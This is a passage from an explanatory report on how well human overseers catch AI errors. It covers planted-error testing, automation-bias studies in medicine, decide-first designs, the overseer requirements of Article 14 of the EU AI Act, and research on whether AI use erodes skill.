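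An employer can collect more data by planting errors in ordinary work, as long as someone removes them before they do harm. If 5% of outputs contained planted errors, an overseer who checked 50 outputs a day would see 100 planted errors in 40 working days. People would be less alert than in an exam, so the results would be more realistic. The employer could also pool the results across people to estimate the shape of the curve for its own staff. If 20 intermediates each judged 25 planted errors, the employer could estimate the group's catch rate to within about 8 percentage points, after allowing for the fact that one person's answers tend to be similar.

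The test results go out of date when the AI changes. A new model may stop making the mistakes in the test and start making others that are harder to spot, so the employer should retest people on recent errors. Retests need new items because, as Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, people may remember the answer to a claim they have seen before. Trattner also recommends specifying which resources people may use during the test. A test that allows web searches measures a different ability from one that does not.

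Measuring how well someone works with AI is a poor substitute for testing them without it. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had used AI gave 0.22 fewer correct answers a minute when they later worked without it. People who had not asked for AI help gave 0.15 more correct answers a minute later than they had earlier.

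### Changing the task instead of the people

An employer can sometimes catch more errors by getting its existing raters to check more outputs, rather than by hiring better ones. Suppose intermediates catch only 20% of errors because they check 40% of wrong outputs and recognise half of the errors when they look. Getting them to check 90% would raise their catch rate to 45%, higher than the novices'. But if they already check 80% and recognise only a quarter of the errors, checking everything would raise their catch rate only to 25%, and the employer would need people who know more.

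*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to direct doctors' attention. The study randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six written cases with or without two accuracy cues. All of the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The other was a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average confidence of three language models.

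According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, red meant that the three models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above that level but under 100%, and green that it was 100%. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Reviewers scored the diagnoses each doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps across all six cases, so the score is not a catch rate. The cues may have helped doctors reject bad advice, accept good advice or both. If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points. The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. One of the three models behind the traffic light was GPT-5.1 itself, and an error that all three models accepted would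 have produced a green light.

Removing information can also help people catch errors. In the mole experiment by Xu and colleagues, some participants saw only the AI's verdict and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model. When the AI was wrong, its advice lowered accuracy by 14.6 points without the explanation and 21.1 points with it. When the AI was right, its advice raised accuracy by 8.6 points without the explanation and 13.4 points with it. By these figures, the explanations improve overall accuracy unless the AI is wrong more than about 42% of the time. An employer that relies on people to catch rare, serious errors might still remove them.

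### Making people decide first

Employers can also make people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to give their first answer before or after seeing the AI's suggestion. Everyone answered twice, so that the effort was similar. Both members of the public and 153 primary care physicians did worse on the cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion first. But in Pesapane's mammogram study, deciding first made little difference to how often radiologists accepted the AI's wrong answers.

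The effect of deciding first may depend on how hard the case is. *The Devil's Advocate* reports an experiment in which 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Deciding first helped them reflect on cases of medium difficulty but could make them worse on difficult ones. The researchers attribute this to professional identity, since experts who have committed to an answer may resist a machine's answer that differs from their own.

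When the AI is usually right, such resistance can do more harm than good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work on written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those who used only ordinary resources scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant overall, but clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did better on final diagnoses and next steps. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so clinicians mostly gained by following it, which makes the trial weak evidence about how well they catch its errors.

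It also showed that seeing the clinician's diagnoses can influence the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it had not. An employer that wants two independent opinions therefore has to hide the clinician's opinion from the AI and the AI's from the clinician.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice seems to add little time. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) found that radiologists who made a provisional decision first took no longer over their cases, although they rated the AI's advice as less useful. The employer also gets a record of what each person would have decided alone, and can use it to check whether their unaided skill is changing.

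### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for unexpected behavior, interpret output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

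These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Most systems already in use by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also softened the Act's separate duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must only take measures to support that knowledge.

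Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not require a test. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not prevent automation bias, so an overseer could understand it well and still miss most errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a different criticism, that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias.

The article is strictest about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it, though national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Either person can block a match, so this is the same rule as letting any reviewer object. If each independently rejected 60% of false matches, 16% would get past both, and more would if the two tended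 to miss the same ones.

### Does using AI wear away the skill to oversee it?

An overseer who passes a test today may be less able to do the job after two years of working with AI. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum article, argues that people keep their competence through practice, and that AI is taking over the practice. It recommends that overseers regularly work without AI, as pilots regularly fly without autopilot. The comparison has some support in research cited by Trattner, which found that airline pilots' rarely used skills got worse, especially mental ones such as navigation and recalling procedures.

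The best-known evidence on whether AI erodes skill comes from Budzyń and colleagues' study of colonoscopy doctors in Poland. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the results and the objections to them. After hospitals introduced AI, the share of examinations done without AI in which experienced doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the study included only 19 doctors. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths probably would have fallen too if the doctors had lost skill, but neither fell significantly. Sánchez treats the finding as a reason for further research, not as proof.

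The Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues followed the same doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after its removal, over 5,013 colonoscopies. They found a polyp of at least 5 mm in these shares of examinations:

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

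Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI use ended than before it began. The less experienced group's final figure was higher, but the increase disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients and other factors. This is reassuring but does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

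Randomized experiments show that even brief use of AI can worsen later work done without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people a chatbot for 11 arithmetic problems and then took it away without warning. Among the 585 participants analyzed, those who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone throughout. People who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the gap between these two groups may reflect differences between the people in them rather than an effect of how they used it.

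People are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. The participants may instead have lost patience, especially as their pay did not depend on correct answers. An overseer who lost patience would check less often but could still recognise errors, and might recover quickly.

Failing to learn in the first place may do more lasting damage. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports on an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned something new with or without AI. Those who used AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it. If intermediates learn less because AI does the difficult parts of their work, fewer of them will become experts, and an employer that now hires only experts would eventually run short.

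There is little evidence about checking claims, the task closest to an overseer's. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed 67 people who discussed news items with an AI fact-checker in three sessions over four weeks. Their accuracy before receiving help fell 6.8 points between the first and last sessions, but the drop was not statistically significant and the study had no comparison group.

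Jacob Sherson of Aarhus University says in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that loss of skill "will be visible only in hindsight". An employer could detect it sooner by adapting an experiment that Trattner proposes. The employer would randomly assign some overseers to keep working with AI and others to do the same work without it for part of each week. After some months, both groups would judge new cases unaided. Trattner warns against taking the AI away for a day and calling the drop in performance lost skill, since anyone with a useful tool does worse without it. A second test, with the AI switched on and errors planted in its output, would show whether the group that had kept practising also caught more of the AI's mistakes.
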